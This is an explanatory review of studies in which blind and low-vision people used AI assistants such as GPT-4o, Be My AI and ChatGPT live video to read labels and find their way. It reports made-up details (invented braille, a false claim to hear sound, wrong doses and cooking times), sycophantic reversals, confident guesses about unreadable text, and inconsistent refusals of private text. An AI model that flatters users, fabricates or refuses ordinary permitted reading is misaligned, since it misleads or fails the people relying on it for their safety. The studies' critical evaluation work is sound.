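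The rule would need careful wording, because allergen information is not always in one place. *Allergen labelling*, a study of 288 food labels in the Netherlands, found that almost all emphasised allergens in the ingredient list, as EU law requires, but that other allergen information varied widely. Many products had a separate allergen section, which did not necessarily repeat the allergens from the ingredient list. Brands often ended the ingredient list with a precautionary warning about allergens that might be present. A user who hears only the allergen section could therefore miss an allergen named elsewhere on the package. Saying "No allergen warning is visible" is riskier still, because a listener could take it to mean that the food is safe, whereas "The ingredient list is not in this photo, so try another side" is harder to misunderstand.

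## Two weeks of label and text questions put to GPT-4o

The man with the soup can has to ask for the sodium figure if the default description leaves it out. In the VisionPal diary study, the source of several earlier examples, Cornell researchers measured how reliable such answers are. Twenty blind and low-vision people each spent two weeks photographing things they wanted to know about and asking GPT-4o about the photos. Few of its initial descriptions contained false information, but more than a third of its responses to questions about text did.

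### How the diaries worked

Be My AI and Seeing AI offer researchers no way to collect usage data, so the Cornell team built VisionPal to work much like them. After each photo and any follow-up chat, participants answered a short survey about what information they had wanted and how satisfying and trustworthy they found the result. The photo, chat and survey together made one diary entry.

The study ran from October to December 2024. Thirteen participants identified as blind and seven as having low vision, and all had used Seeing AI or Be My AI before. They produced 551 entries and completed a survey for 446 of them. They went on to ask 626 questions across 375 of the entries (68.1%).

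Every answer came from one version of GPT-4o, released in August 2024. The researchers gave it no instructions on how to behave beyond asking for a single useful sentence. Be My AI appears to give its model longer instructions, so a commercial app running the same model might have done somewhat better. Newer models may also do better, though in *VIABench* (2026), a benchmark of videos from blind people, open models generally hallucinated much more than closed ones.

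The participants' experience could have lowered or raised the error rate, since they probably took better photos than newcomers would but may also have asked for finer detail. They knew that researchers would see every photo, so they may have kept some private papers out of the diaries. The app's daily reminders could have prompted questions that participants didn't urgently need answered, and about 6% of entries were attempts to find out what the app could do. The holiday season also influenced some entries, such as one about a stuffed turkey that a participant was cooking from the instructions on its packaging. Three people asked 174 of the 626 questions, so the totals disproportionately reflect their habits.

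### Accurate descriptions, less accurate answers

The descriptions averaged 2.91 out of 3 on the Cornell scale, which deducts one point for a single hallucination and two points for two or more. The average sounds nearly perfect partly because an app with one false statement in every description would still score 2.

The researchers scored the answers in two steps. They first decided whether the photo contained enough evidence to answer the question. A photo can show whether a cat is awake, for example, but they considered a question about the cat's emotions unanswerable. They judged 549 of the 626 questions answerable.

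They then sorted the responses to those 549 into seven categories. A partially correct answer left something out but contained nothing false, such as one that gave only some of a shirt's colours. A partially incorrect answer mixed true and false information, such as cooking instructions with a wrong temperature. The other categories were correct, incorrect, abstained, ignored the question, and no response because of a technical failure. The table combines some of these categories.

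| Response | All answerable questions (549) | Text and graphics only (156) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or partially correct | 346 (63.0%) | 64 (41.0%) |
| Partly or wholly incorrect | 122 (22.2%) | 54 (34.6%) |
| Abstained | 59 (10.8%) | 28 (17.9%) |
| Ignored the question or failed to respond | 22 (4.0%) | 10 (6.4%) |

Of the 550 scored descriptions, 45 (8.2%) contained something false, compared with 22.2% of responses to questions. A response to a question was therefore almost three times as likely to mislead. The descriptions' score of 2.91 out of 3 is harder to compare with that error rate.

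The 22.2% figure understates the risk to a user who gets an answer, because the 549 questions include some that GPT-4o refused or ignored and some that never got a response. GPT-4o answered 468 questions, and 26.1% of those answers were partly or wholly false. It answered 118 questions about text and graphics, and 54 of those answers (45.8%) contained something false.

GPT-4o had an advantage in its descriptions because it could choose what to mention. Li, Wang and colleagues point out in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) that a model can stay correct by saying little. The model loses that choice when it has to answer a question, and people tend to ask about whatever the description omitted, which on a package is often the small print.

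The Cornell team suspects that training is also a cause. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer a plausible guess to an admission of doubt. Both explanations could be true, but a study of one model cannot separate their effects.

The published error rates also leave out the 77 questions that could not be answered from the photos, where abstaining matters most. GPT-4o's confident answers about unreadable text suggest that it sometimes guessed instead. Across all 626 questions, it answered between 19.5% and 31.8% falsely, depending on whether it gave false answers to none or all of those 77.

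Training can probably reduce this kind of guessing. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) describes a small model trained to decline to answer when parts of a degraded document were unclear. On its developers' benchmark, the model scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o in hallucination-free accuracy.

### Doses, cooking times and invented braille

GPT-4o often made mistakes when exact numbers mattered, especially in cooking instructions and medicine doses. It gave participants wrong temperatures, times and portion sizes. Some answers about cooking instructions gave the wrong number of servings or left out a key detail such as the cooking time.

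Misreading one digit on a medicine label can cause harm. Someone who hears "200 mg" for a 100 mg tablet may take too few, and the reverse mistake could lead to a double dose. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of assistive navigation technology, lists a hallucinated medication dose among the errors that can cause physical harm.

A wrong medicine strength may also sound normal. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reports that multimodal models read meaningful words accurately but failed when meaningless strings replaced them, which suggests that the models rely partly on which words are likely to appear. This would help them read a blurred "tablets", but would help much less with the number before "mg", because many medicines come in several strengths.

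The study does not show how often GPT-4o misread doses, because its 156 questions about text and graphics also covered things like signs and letters. An allergen question such as "Does this contain nuts?" would probably be in a separate category, for questions that ask the model to confirm something. GPT-4o answered 68.3% of the 104 questions in that category correctly, which is better than its record on text but still poor for someone with an allergy.

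Answering some questions took more than reading the label accurately. In an early analysis of 60 entries, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues describe a participant who asked how much Tylenol to take. The package gives a standard dose, but the right amount can depend on the person's health and other medicines. A model might combine the printed directions with general medical knowledge, and a listener could not tell which part came from the package.

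Another participant asked for an explanation, suited to a blind person, of how to change a printer's ink cartridge. GPT-4o described braille labels on the cartridges, but there were none. This is in a way the opposite of presuming sight, because the model adapted its advice to a blind user by inventing something for him to feel. He could at least discover the mistake by touch, which a blind user can't do when the model misreads a number on a flat label.

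### Three questions about one label

Suppose a user asks how long to heat a ready meal, at what temperature, and how many people it serves. If each response has a 34.6% chance of containing something false, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the three contains something false is 1 − 0.654³, or about 72%.

That figure does not count refusals as errors. If GPT-4o answers all three questions, the error rate per answer is 45.8%, and the chance of at least one error rises to about 84%.

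Errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because all three questions concern the same photo. If half of all photos were clear and produced errors 10% of the time, and the other half were poor and produced them 59.2% of the time, the average would still be 34.6%. But a user with a clear photo would have a 27% chance of at least one error in three answers, and a user with a poor one would have a 93% chance. Across both groups, the chance would fall from 72% to 60%. The true figure for VisionPal may well be below 72% for this reason, although the risk for users with poor photos would be higher than the average.

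Errors can also spread through a conversation. VisionPal sent GPT-4o the whole chat with each new question, so an early mistake stayed in the model's input. Li and colleagues tested models in automated conversations about ordinary pictures, with and without the earlier exchanges. With the history, about 30% of the objects the models mentioned in later turns were not in the picture, compared with 21% to 25% without it.

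*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harsher case, with six-turn conversations in which the user makes a false claim in the third turn. GPT-5 answered 68% of questions correctly in the first turn but only 49% in the fifth. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 62% to 11%. In the sixth turn, the user told the models to look closely at the image again, and accuracy rose to 78% for GPT-5 and 74% for Gemini. Each turn used a different kind of question, so differences in difficulty may explain part of these changes.

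Spreading affects how many errors follow the first, not the chance of at least one. If GPT-4o misreads the number of servings, for example, it may repeat the wrong number when the user asks how much salt is in each one. Telling the app to look again might help, but a new photo in a new conversation seems safer because the new conversation doesn't contain the earlier mistake. Pressing the model for confirmation is a weak check. Li and colleagues found that models often changed correct details when pressed in follow-up questions.

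### High trust, few noticed errors

Participants rated VisionPal 3.76 out of 5 for trust and 4.13 for satisfaction. Both were clear improvements on the older captioning app that Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested in *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*. Trust in that app averaged 2.43 on a four-point scale, where VisionPal's rating would be about 3.07.

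Only 26 of the 446 completed surveys (5.8%) gave one of the two lowest trust ratings. Those ratings typically came from people who had caught a mistake, either by acting on the answer or by asking someone sighted. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mould on it. GPT-4o answered that none was visible, but a friend with him could see some. If he had been alone, he might have rated the answer highly and eaten the cheese. The ratings therefore show how people felt about the errors they noticed, but are little help in judging the errors they missed.

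Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also judged a higher share of answers correct in the early analysis (58 of 80, or 72.5%) than in the full study (56.6%). The early figure came from only six participants, and the researchers later changed their scoring categories, so the difference does not mean the app got worse. The average trust rating was almost identical in the two analyses.

One participant said that she gradually stopped cross-checking the app because it had been right so often. But the app is much less reliable at reading medicine labels than at describing things, and a user who hears mostly accurate descriptions may come to trust its label readings too.

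Blind users may trust an app that guesses more than one that expresses doubt. In their comparison of long answers, Huh and colleagues found that blind raters trusted Gemini's short answers partly because GPT-4V and human experts expressed uncertainty more often. Sighted raters who could see the photos rated Gemini's answers significantly lower for correctness.

### Refusals over private text

All 59 of GPT-4o's abstentions were on questions that the researchers had judged answerable from the photo. It declined 28 questions about text, mostly because it treated the content as sensitive, and another 15 about the identity of people or objects.

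GPT-4o was inconsistent about when it refused to read personal details or describe people. It transcribed one man's letter in full, including details of his salary payments, but refused to read similar details from another man's mail. It refused to tell one woman about gender or eye colour, yet described two other participants' appearance when they asked about themselves. Another participant accidentally got around the filter when his request to describe a man came out as "Discord a man there".

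The researchers conclude that the refusals depended on the content, the wording and the composition of the photo. Chance may also have played a part, because a model can respond differently to the same request. Repeating each request several times would have helped tell these explanations apart.

If an app refuses to read the name and address on an envelope, a blind person may have to show it to a relative or a stranger, which is worse for privacy. A similar refusal could keep them from learning the dose of a medicine, since pharmacy labels often print it next to the patient's name. Sensitive material, such as medical or financial information, appeared in 16.5% of diary entries, so a filter triggered by private details can affect a substantial share of everyday use.

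Excessive refusals also occur with questions that don't involve private text. When Huh and colleagues tested GPT-4V on questions that crowd workers had considered answerable, 38% of its answers included a statement that it could not answer, compared with 6% of the human experts' answers. The usual reason was an unclear photo.

### The "visual assistant" skill

The Cornell team distinguishes captioning, which GPT-4o did well, from what they call the "visual assistant" skill, which it often lacked. They divide this skill into nine behaviours, most of which clearly correspond to complaints and failures in the study.

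| Behaviour | What went wrong or what participants lacked |
|---|---|
| Neutral, factual communication | The app called a scene a "warm setting", and one participant found such language manipulative |
| Adapting to the user's preferences | One participant wanted much more detail, while another disliked having to prompt for it |
| Working towards the user's goal | The app described the photo without asking what the person needed to know |
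| Guidance on taking the photo | Participants wanted to hear that a receipt was upside down and how to retake the photo |
| Comprehensive information | The app sometimes summarised a label instead of reading it, or left out the cooking time |
| Awareness of the user's situation | Asking questions aloud was awkward in public |
| Privacy protection | The app read one person's private mail in full and refused another's |
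| Openness about uncertainty | The app gave confident answers about unreadable text |
| Handing over to a better source | The app invented braille labels instead of suggesting the printer's manual |

The researchers base seven of the nine behaviours at least partly on the diaries and interviews. They take the other two, protecting privacy and handing over to a person when a task is beyond the model, from earlier research, although the diaries contain failures that fit both. *From White Canes to Edge AI* recommends five of the nine, including handing over and being open about uncertainty.

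According to the researchers, developers could teach these behaviours in training or describe them in an app's system prompt, and users could adjust them in the settings. The study did not test whether these changes would reduce errors. VisionPal's prompt was so short that adding even a few instructions would make a useful comparison, such as instructions to flag unclear numbers and request a closer photo.

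The researchers also argue that models are already capable enough for designers to look beyond accuracy alone. That seems right for descriptions, but it is harder to accept for labels because nearly half of GPT-4o's answers about text and graphics contained something false. An app could ask about the user's goal, reply in a neutral tone and still misread a medicine's dose. Of the nine behaviours, being open about uncertainty and guiding the user in taking the photo seem most likely to prevent such mistakes, because they give the user a reason to try again and a way to do it.

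The researchers' example of comprehensive information is well meant but assumes that the user can see. In it, an assistant identifies a chocolate cake and adds "please check the nutritional label for potential allergens". That advice would be usable only if the assistant also offered to read the label from another photo. Their example of photo guidance suits a blind user better because it asks the user to turn a can slowly clockwise until the app plays a sound.

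## Ten days of everyday use of Be My AI

In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 11 blind people to use Be My AI, the app that VisionPal imitated, for ten days and share their conversations. Participants got what they wanted from most of the conversations. But they often had to hear a long description before they could ask their question, and some never managed to photograph the text they needed.

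### The lab session and the diaries

Thirteen people joined the University of Maryland study and 11 finished it. Of those 11, four were totally blind and seven were legally blind, which can leave some usable sight. Nine were women. Nearly all 11 had used Be My Eyes before, but fewer than half mentioned its AI feature.

Each participant first came to the lab and used Be My AI for five tasks. They read an error message on a laptop, looked for the exit in an unfamiliar hallway, and found the nutrition facts on a box of Lipton soup mix. Then they had to find the same box somewhere in the lab, and then a belonging of their own, such as keys. During these tasks, the researchers taught them several ways to steer the app's answers, such as asking for less detail or explaining their goal.

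The diary began a day or two later, and participants used the app wherever they liked. The researchers asked each of them for at least 25 interactions, with a note on what they had been trying to do, and received between 22 and 48 from each. An interaction is a photo, its description and any exchanges that follow. In a final interview, participants went through their diary interactions with a researcher. The lab sessions produced 55 interactions and the diaries 363, or 418 in total.

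The researchers published 408 of them, leaving out ten at participants' request and redacting 43 images or texts that contained personal information. IAM Lab's *Ask & Prompt Dataset* contains each participant's photos and the text of the conversations. Unlike VizWiz, it includes follow-up questions and retaken photos. Other researchers can use it to test newer models, although a participant's second question may make little sense if the new model answers the first one differently.

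Participants used versions 6.0 to 6.3 of the app. *A new update, 6.1 for Be My Eyes is in the app* (Turner, 2025) is a mailing list post about version 6.1 from February 2025, so the diaries probably date from around then, when the app probably ran on GPT-4o. Participants were in a familiar place in 87.9% of diary interactions and in no hurry in 84.8%, so the results reflect relaxed use in familiar places more than use under pressure.

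### Ten words in, 160 words out

In the diaries, participants typed or dictated a median of 10 words per interaction, and the app's median response was 160 words long. In the lab, the medians were 20 and 242. At an ordinary speaking speed, 160 words take about a minute to hear, though many experienced screen-reader users listen much faster.

The app's design explains part of this imbalance, because Be My AI describes the first photo before the user can ask a question. Six of the 11 participants considered this a serious limitation. One, who had looked for her keys in an unfamiliar room, complained that she had a question before taking the picture but first had to hear a lot of information she did not want. Another wanted to ask, before photographing a product, how much protein it contained.

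The default description made some questions unnecessary. In 38 diary interactions, about 10% of the total, the participant asked nothing further, and nearly all of these interactions met the participant's goal. Only 8.8% of diary interactions involved a request to identify something, compared with 44% in an older sample of VizWiz questions. The researchers suggest that Be My AI's description usually names the object before the user can ask.

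The description can also help users check the photo. If the man with the soup can could send his question with his first photo, he might get a number sooner but not hear that only the front of the can was in view. An app could avoid this problem by answering the question first and then saying which side of the package the photo shows.

### Long responses that still leave things out

A long response can still be incomplete. In the lab, participants said they got too much information when the app read out entire ingredient lists. But when one woman photographed a large restaurant menu during the diary study, the app repeatedly left out sections, and she had to ask for them several times. She would have preferred to hear the headings first, such as appetizers and desserts, and then choose one. This would help a user notice that the app had skipped a section, but only if the list of headings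 was complete, and the app could leave out headings too.

Long responses also make omissions harder to notice. A sighted reader can scan a page for the word "sodium" and see within seconds that it is missing, while a listener may have to hear the whole response to find out. One participant, searching for her TV remote in a hurry, wanted the app to just tell her when the remote was not in the picture so that she could take the next photo sooner.

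When an interaction failed, it was often because the necessary information, often text on packaging, was missing from the photo or unreadable. Taking more photos resolved 66% of these cases, which the study's breakdown of questions implies was about 38 of 58. If so, roughly one in six diary interactions started without the necessary information, and about 20 ended without it.

One of the unsuccessful participants wanted the directions for using a razor. She took three photos of the box, but none included the instructions, and she gave up. Another found bottles very difficult and never got a clear picture despite trying many angles and distances. The 66% is the share of interactions that participants eventually rescued, not the chance that any one extra photo will help. The longest interactions contained up to 11 photos.

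Some questions would have been hard to answer from any photo. One participant asked for the dimensions of her sofa so that she could choose a cover, and another asked the app to guess the depth of some snow. The researchers noticed that Be My AI consistently avoided estimating measurements and distances, which they count as a limitation. For the sofa, at least, declining to answer was probably better than guessing, because a cover chosen from a wrong measurement might not fit.

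### Errors that participants caught or accepted

One woman asked Be My AI for the expiry date on a bag of salad, and it answered "February 2024". She knew the salad could not be that old. If the app had been wrong by only a week, the date would have sounded plausible, and she might have eaten spoiled salad or thrown out a fresh bag.

Another participant asked about a dog bed in a supermarket, and the app gave its price as $699.90. He asked whether the price was actually $69.99, and the app then gave the correct figure. But his question contained the right answer, so the correction may have been sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The researchers could not tell whether the app had checked the photo again. Asking it to read the price again, without suggesting a figure, would have been a better test.

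A few participants accepted wrong answers, typically about text in complicated layouts such as microwave control panels and washing machine knobs. Most people know roughly what a dog bed costs and can notice a wrong price, but they don't know where each setting should be on an unfamiliar dial. The app's answers about these layouts were also hard to verify. One participant trusted what the app read from packages because she assumed it would not make up information.

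The researchers sorted the 363 diary interactions into 286 fairly short ones that succeeded, 53 that failed, and 24 long ones with mixed results. The success rate was therefore between 79% and 85%, depending on how many of the long ones succeeded. This rate relies on participants' own reports, so an interaction could count as a success even if the participant had accepted an error, such as a misread dial. The Cornell researchers instead compared VisionPal's answers with the photos, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

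Participants could also be generous in judging the app. In the lab, one woman told it that its response was helpful even though she could not find the door from its answers alone. The failures were also unevenly spread, with all 53 in the middle group coming from five participants. The study had only 11 participants, so replacing a few of them could have noticeably changed the overall rate.

### Where "top left of the image" is

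In 9.6% of diary interactions, participants asked where something was. By default, Be My AI gave locations relative to the photo, such as "top left of the image", which participants found hard to act on.

Suppose a woman wants a jar from a pantry shelf and hears that it is at the top left of the image. She has to work out which shelves are in the photo, based on where the phone was pointing and how far away she was holding it. If the phone was pointing down, the top of the image could be a shelf at knee height. Once she lowers the phone to reach for the jar, she loses even the rough sense of direction she got from holding it.

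Participants wanted directions that started from something they could feel or already knew. One asked for phrases like "to the left of your hand", or the number of steps from where she was standing. Another suggested giving directions from an object whose position he knew, such as his laptop.

A hand is a good reference point because the user can feel where it is and the photo can show both the hand and the target. A laptop is useful because it stays in place when the user turns, while what is on their left changes. Steps are more difficult because they require an estimate of distance, which the app tended not to give. A wrong estimate could also be dangerous, and Be My Eyes states in its terms that the app is not meant to be a mobility aid.

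Good directions may also need to mention objects near the one the user is looking for. When looking for the soup mix in the lab, one participant asked whether any cups of liquid were near it, because she didn't want to spill anything.

Some participants got better directions by asking for them. The woman who wanted directions relative to her hand asked which shelf a box of food was on, counting from the top, because she could count shelves by touch. She also asked whether the box was behind something. Another time, she told the app that her next photo would show her touching a bottle, and asked whether she needed to move left, right, up or down. These methods could be slow, and it took her ten exchanges with the app to find the ranch dressing in her refrigerator.

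Another participant told the app that she was blind and needed to know what was around an object. Be My AI then described the nearby items in more detail and gave their positions relative to the object. It is odd that she had to explain this to an app made for blind people, as she might to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT.

The exchange does not show how much the mention of blindness mattered, because she also asked directly for the surrounding objects in the same message. Sending the same request without the word "blind" would help separate the two effects. Either way, Be My Eyes could add such a request to the app's standing instructions so users would not have to make it themselves.

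### Camera advice that did not say where to aim

When a photo was poor, Be My AI gave advice such as making sure the room was well lit, holding the camera steady, or adjusting the angle to capture a whole screen. In most cases, however, the object was out of focus or partly out of frame. Holding the camera steady does not help if part of the object is missing from the picture, and "adjust the angle" does not tell the user which way to turn the phone. The lighting advice may have been the least useful, because according to Be My Eyes the app turns on the flash automatically in low light.

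Useful advice would specify what was missing and which way to move. VizWiz crowd workers did this more than a decade earlier when they told a user that a boxed meal was mostly out of frame to the right. The participant who struggled with bottles asked Be My AI how to improve her picture but still could not get a clear one.

Another participant had trouble with rounded bottles and cans. He wanted cues like those of the iPhone's camera, which says "centered" or "tilt left" while the user is still aiming. Be My AI's advice arrived only after he had taken the photo and waited, and by then he might have moved the phone or the can. The Be My AI users interviewed by Xie and colleagues also lacked real-time feedback, and compensated with human help or their own mobility skills.

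### What prompting could repair

Most participants simply asked questions. On average, about three-quarters of a participant's diary interactions included at least one question. Participants also tried all the techniques the researchers had taught them and came up with some of their own. They mostly developed the last technique in the table themselves.

| What the user adds | Example | How participants took to it |
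|---|---|---|
| A verdict on the response | "Not helpful" | Ten tried it in the lab, but six disliked it, partly because it was too vague |
| A level of detail | "Less detail" | More than half used it in their diaries, mainly to get shorter answers |
| A goal | "I follow a low carb diet. Is this a good food for me?" | Nine tried it in the lab, and eight favoured it in the final interview |
| A reason for the request | "I only care about finding the soup box" | Only five tried it in the lab, and few used it afterwards |
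| A description of the object | "The sanitizer has the blue cap" | Ten liked the idea, but it appeared in only 6.6% of diary interactions |
| A series of smaller questions | Which shelf is it on, and is it behind something? | Nine used it in their diaries |

More participants changed their minds about stating a goal than about any other technique. One participant, who was trying to eat less sodium, said in the lab that she saw no need to tell the app this, since she could ask how much sodium the soup mix contained. She later stated her goals repeatedly in her diary and named this as a favourite technique. Another found that the app retained his goal when he sent more photos in the same conversation, which saved him time.

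For the man with the soup can, a direct question is probably still better because he wants one number. If he asks whether the soup is good for him, the answer may leave out the number and depend on the model's definition of a low-salt diet. Stating his goal is more useful when he doesn't know which part of the label matters.

Asking users to describe an object's appearance can presume sight. One participant did not know what her own keychain looked like. Another was searching for a box of Pop-Tarts and could say only that they might be strawberry. The researchers suspect this is why participants rarely used the technique at home after liking it in the lab, and they suggest letting users provide example photos instead.

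Asking a series of smaller questions could recover information that the app had left out. One man began doing this after the app omitted parts of a picture as "inappropriate". Another participant, who used this method while cooking, found it slow but called it the only way to be sure that a response was completely correct. It can't guarantee that, because a model can also give wrong answers to small questions.

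Rewording a prompt cannot recover text that is outside the photo, and every correction takes another exchange and more listening. The 24 longest interactions had a median of 10.5 rounds and a maximum of 21. They also involved the most prompting, and their results were mixed. People are more likely to try prompting when an interaction is already going badly, so these results don't show that prompting made things worse. The study also cannot show how much any technique helped, because the researchers did not test the same photo and question with and without it.

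Participants also made this effort when they were in a hurry, which is when a short answer is most valuable. They used these techniques in 46% of hurried interactions, compared with 54% of the others. One participant suggested a button that would reduce the response to the bare minimum, such as telling him that his clothes had no stain.

Be My AI also did not save preferences between conversations. One woman who often photographed meat had to ask about its colour and marbling each time. In the lab, the researchers had asked participants to imagine that the app would save what they told it. Some techniques might therefore be more useful in an app that does this than they were in Be My AI.

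### Changes to the app since the study

Be My Eyes (2025) added spoken shortcuts for iPhones in its winter release, which Turner identified as version 6.1, possibly while the study was still running. "Read with Be My Eyes" reads a document aloud, and "Describe quickly with Be My Eyes" summarizes an image. An iPhone user could choose in advance between text and a short description, though this is not the same as asking about sodium. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues say that the versions they used differed only in minor fixes and language support, and they do not mention the shortcuts. Their finding that the app offered no control over length may therefore be slightly too strong for iPhone users with version 6.1 or later.

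Be My AI still seems to describe a photo before the user asks a question about it. An undated Be My Eyes help page tells users to take a picture, listen to the description and then tap "Ask more". The notes for version 7.12.0 on Apple's App Store mention only minor fixes, improvements and more languages. In its May newsletter, Be My Eyes (2026) promoted a version for work and a way to call friends or relatives instead of volunteers, neither of which changes how Be My AI handles a photo.

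Be My Eyes (2026) announced a Mac version in July. It uses AI to describe screenshots, images and photos, according to Ingber's AFB review, *Be My Eyes Comes to the Mac*.

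## ChatGPT's live video asks blind users to look

Live video lets users talk to the model while the camera is running, which should spare them the unwanted first description and late camera advice they got from Be My AI. OpenAI brought it to ChatGPT on 12 December 2024 as Advanced Voice with Video, a paid feature with a daily limit. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiences of eight blind and low-vision people who used it. ChatGPT read several labels correctly, but when the text was out of view, it sometimes described what such a label usually contains and told the user to check.

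### Eight people and nine tasks

Six of the participants were blind and two had low vision. All but one already used apps such as Be My AI or Seeing AI. Each spent two hours with the University of Michigan researchers in unfamiliar places.

Four of the nine tasks involved objects: a souvenir cup, two seasoning bottles, four spray bottles, and a mix of juice cartons and chocolate bars. In the other five, participants had to find an umbrella in a room, find the stairs or lift, learn what the building looked like inside, find a sheltered bench outdoors, and work out how to tell a rideshare driver where they were.

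The researchers wanted to see how people used the feature and did not expect them to finish every task. They sorted the transcripts into themes without counting errors, so the study has no error rate. The closest figure is that six of the eight participants were confused or frustrated when ChatGPT asked them to look at something. Even in a random sample of blind users, that result would be compatible with a true share of about 35% to 97% (a 95% exact interval). This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through local mailing lists and people they already knew.

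### Three requests for the ingredients

A woman who has been blind since birth held up two seasoning bottles to the camera, one of oregano and one of a chili lime blend, and asked about the ingredients. Each bottle had four sides, and the side she was showing had no nutritional information.

ChatGPT answered that the oregano was just dried oregano leaves. It said the blend "usually has" chili pepper, salt and citric acid, and sometimes sugar or garlic. The word "usually" was the only hint that ChatGPT had not read this list off the bottle.

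She asked again, this time for the ingredients listed on the bottles. ChatGPT replied that the oregano "should just list organic oregano". Its list for the blend now left out garlic and included lime oil, although she was holding the same bottle. It then told her she could check the label for exact details.

So she asked ChatGPT to check the label for her. It agreed, gave almost the same list, then asked whether she was able to read the ingredients off the label.

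After three requests, she still did not know what the label on the blend said. ChatGPT made this omission harder to fix by never mentioning that the ingredients were out of view. She could have turned the bottles if it had asked.

The advice to check the label and the question about reading it both presume sight. A sighted shopper could turn the bottle and find out whether it contains garlic, but the blind user knows only what the typical recipe contains.

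It is less clear whether ChatGPT was hallucinating. The first answer says what such a blend "usually has", so it makes no claim about this bottle. The third comes closer to making one, because ChatGPT had just agreed to check the label and a listener would reasonably take the answer as the result. Someone who counted only plainly false statements might find nothing wrong with any of the three answers. The woman complained that she asked for specifics and "he gave generalities".

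### A calorie range that fitted none of the cartons

In the juice task, ChatGPT gave a typical calorie range that was well above the number printed on any of the cartons. Participants had two cartons of apple juice, with 100 and 35 calories, and a carton of lemonade with 100, and had to find the apple juice with fewer calories. When one woman asked about the calories, ChatGPT replied that they vary by brand, gave a typical range of 150 to 170 per serving, and told her to check the label.

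None of the cartons was in that range, and its lower end is more than four times the figure for the lighter juice. An accurate average would not have helped her tell the two apple juices apart either, because it would have been the same for both. The man with the soup can would have the same problem if he had bought a low-sodium version. People often read a label to find out how a product differs from the usual one, which they cannot learn from a typical value.

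### Labels in plain view

ChatGPT did better when the text was facing the camera. A participant with low vision held up three chocolate bars and asked which had the most cocoa. ChatGPT correctly gave the percentages as 70, 55 and 65, and picked the first. Cocoa percentages are usually printed in large type on the front of a bar, so they were probably easier to read than an ingredient list.

Another man asked ChatGPT to read the label on a chocolate bar. It asked him to angle the bar to reduce the glare and, when he wasn't sure how, suggested tilting it a bit away from the light. He tried that, and ChatGPT confirmed that the view was better and read him the label. With a photo app, he would have needed a new picture for each attempt. The advice suited him because he can perceive light. Someone with no light perception might not know where the light was coming from, and would need an instruction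 such as "tip the top edge towards you".

ChatGPT asked for a better view of the chocolate but not of the seasoning. One difference may explain this: the chocolate label was visible but hard to read, while the seasoning's ingredients were not in view. Luo and colleagues found that models often fail to detect when part of an object is missing. But Chang and colleagues found no consistent pattern in when ChatGPT gave specific or general answers.

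### Asking the user what is there

During the navigation tasks, ChatGPT sometimes asked participants with little or no sight for the information they wanted from it, even though it had their camera feed. When one woman was looking for an entrance, it asked whether there were any signs or doors in front of her. When another wanted to know about her surroundings, it asked if she noticed any signs or landmarks. It asked a third, who was searching for the umbrella, if she saw a closet or storage area.

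In a later task, ChatGPT also told the woman who had been looking for the umbrella that the lift should be behind a wooden door. When she asked how it knew, it said it had assumed this from typical building layouts, and that a sign or button panel would confirm it. She might have been able to find a button panel by touch, but ChatGPT did not suggest this.

ChatGPT told another participant that she might have to check a sign, which requires sight, or ask someone nearby. She found the suggestion to ask someone dismissive, explaining that people do not want others to know they cannot see, and that asking a stranger forces them to reveal it.

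### Telling ChatGPT about blindness

Several participants tried to get better help by telling ChatGPT that they were blind. One man began by saying that he was blind and was trying to find an umbrella in an unfamiliar room. He had learned to do this with a photo app that avoided describing people unless he said he was blind. ChatGPT gave him no extra help. With the others, it usually kept making suggestions that only a sighted person could use.

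The man with the chocolate bar tried a different approach, saying he wanted to describe a cup in non-visual language for a blind person who had never seen. ChatGPT asked him what colour or pattern was on it. This misunderstanding is partly excusable, because he had not said that he was blind himself or that the cup was in front of the camera. When he explained that he meant the cup in the picture, ChatGPT mentioned a colourful pattern with illustrations or landmarks. It then asked whether he could feel any differences in texture. This shifted the conversation from sight to touch, as he wanted, but left him to describe the cup. When he said he could feel some, ChatGPT told him that the design might be raised.

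Later, outdoors, he explicitly told ChatGPT that he was blind and asked what he could mention to his driver. ChatGPT claimed that it could "hear the sound" and suggested mentioning any pillars or columns around him. When he asked whether it was really processing sound, it said it could not. The claim looks like an attempt to adapt to his blindness by making something up, like the braille labels that GPT-4o invented in the VisionPal diaries.

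A more specific request worked better. ChatGPT told a woman with some usable vision to head for a building's glass doors. She replied that she couldn't necessarily see them and asked for a landmark she might be able to detect. It directed her towards a bright area, and she reached the entrance while listening for people coming in. She had told ChatGPT what kind of clue she could use, which "I am blind" does not do, but a single exchange can't establish that this made the difference.

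Chang and colleagues suggest that assistants should let users save a profile of their vision. This would spare people repeating themselves, but saving "I am blind" in a profile may work no better than telling the assistant during a conversation. The profile would probably also need instructions, such as never telling the user to read a label.

### How ruby grapefruit became peppermint citrus

The spray-bottle task produced a clear case of sycophancy. A woman held two identical bottles, both with a ruby grapefruit scent, and ChatGPT named the scent correctly. When she asked if it was sure the scent wasn't peppermint citrus, ChatGPT answered that if the label said peppermint citrus, then that was definitely the scent, although she had not claimed that the label said so.

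Next she asked what the label did say. An open question like this ought to help, but ChatGPT replied that the scent was "definitely peppermint citrus" and that the product was 99.9% effective against germs. She asked again if it was sure, and it said yes, this time citing the label. Finally she asked where ruby grapefruit had come from, and ChatGPT apologised for misspeaking and thanked her for catching the mistake.

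None of the four bottles in the task was peppermint citrus. ChatGPT first replied to her suggestion by saying that the scent depended on the label, but two replies later it stated that the label said peppermint citrus. Anyone who heard only the end of the conversation would have taken this for a confident reading, supported by other details from the bottle.

Unlike the suggested dog bed price in the Be My AI diaries, this suggestion was wrong, and ChatGPT had started with the right answer. It is therefore much more likely that ChatGPT simply agreed than that it checked the label again. The open question may have failed because the wrong scent had already been mentioned. Newer models can have the same weakness, since GPT-5 also became less accurate after a user's false claim in Jiang and colleagues' test.

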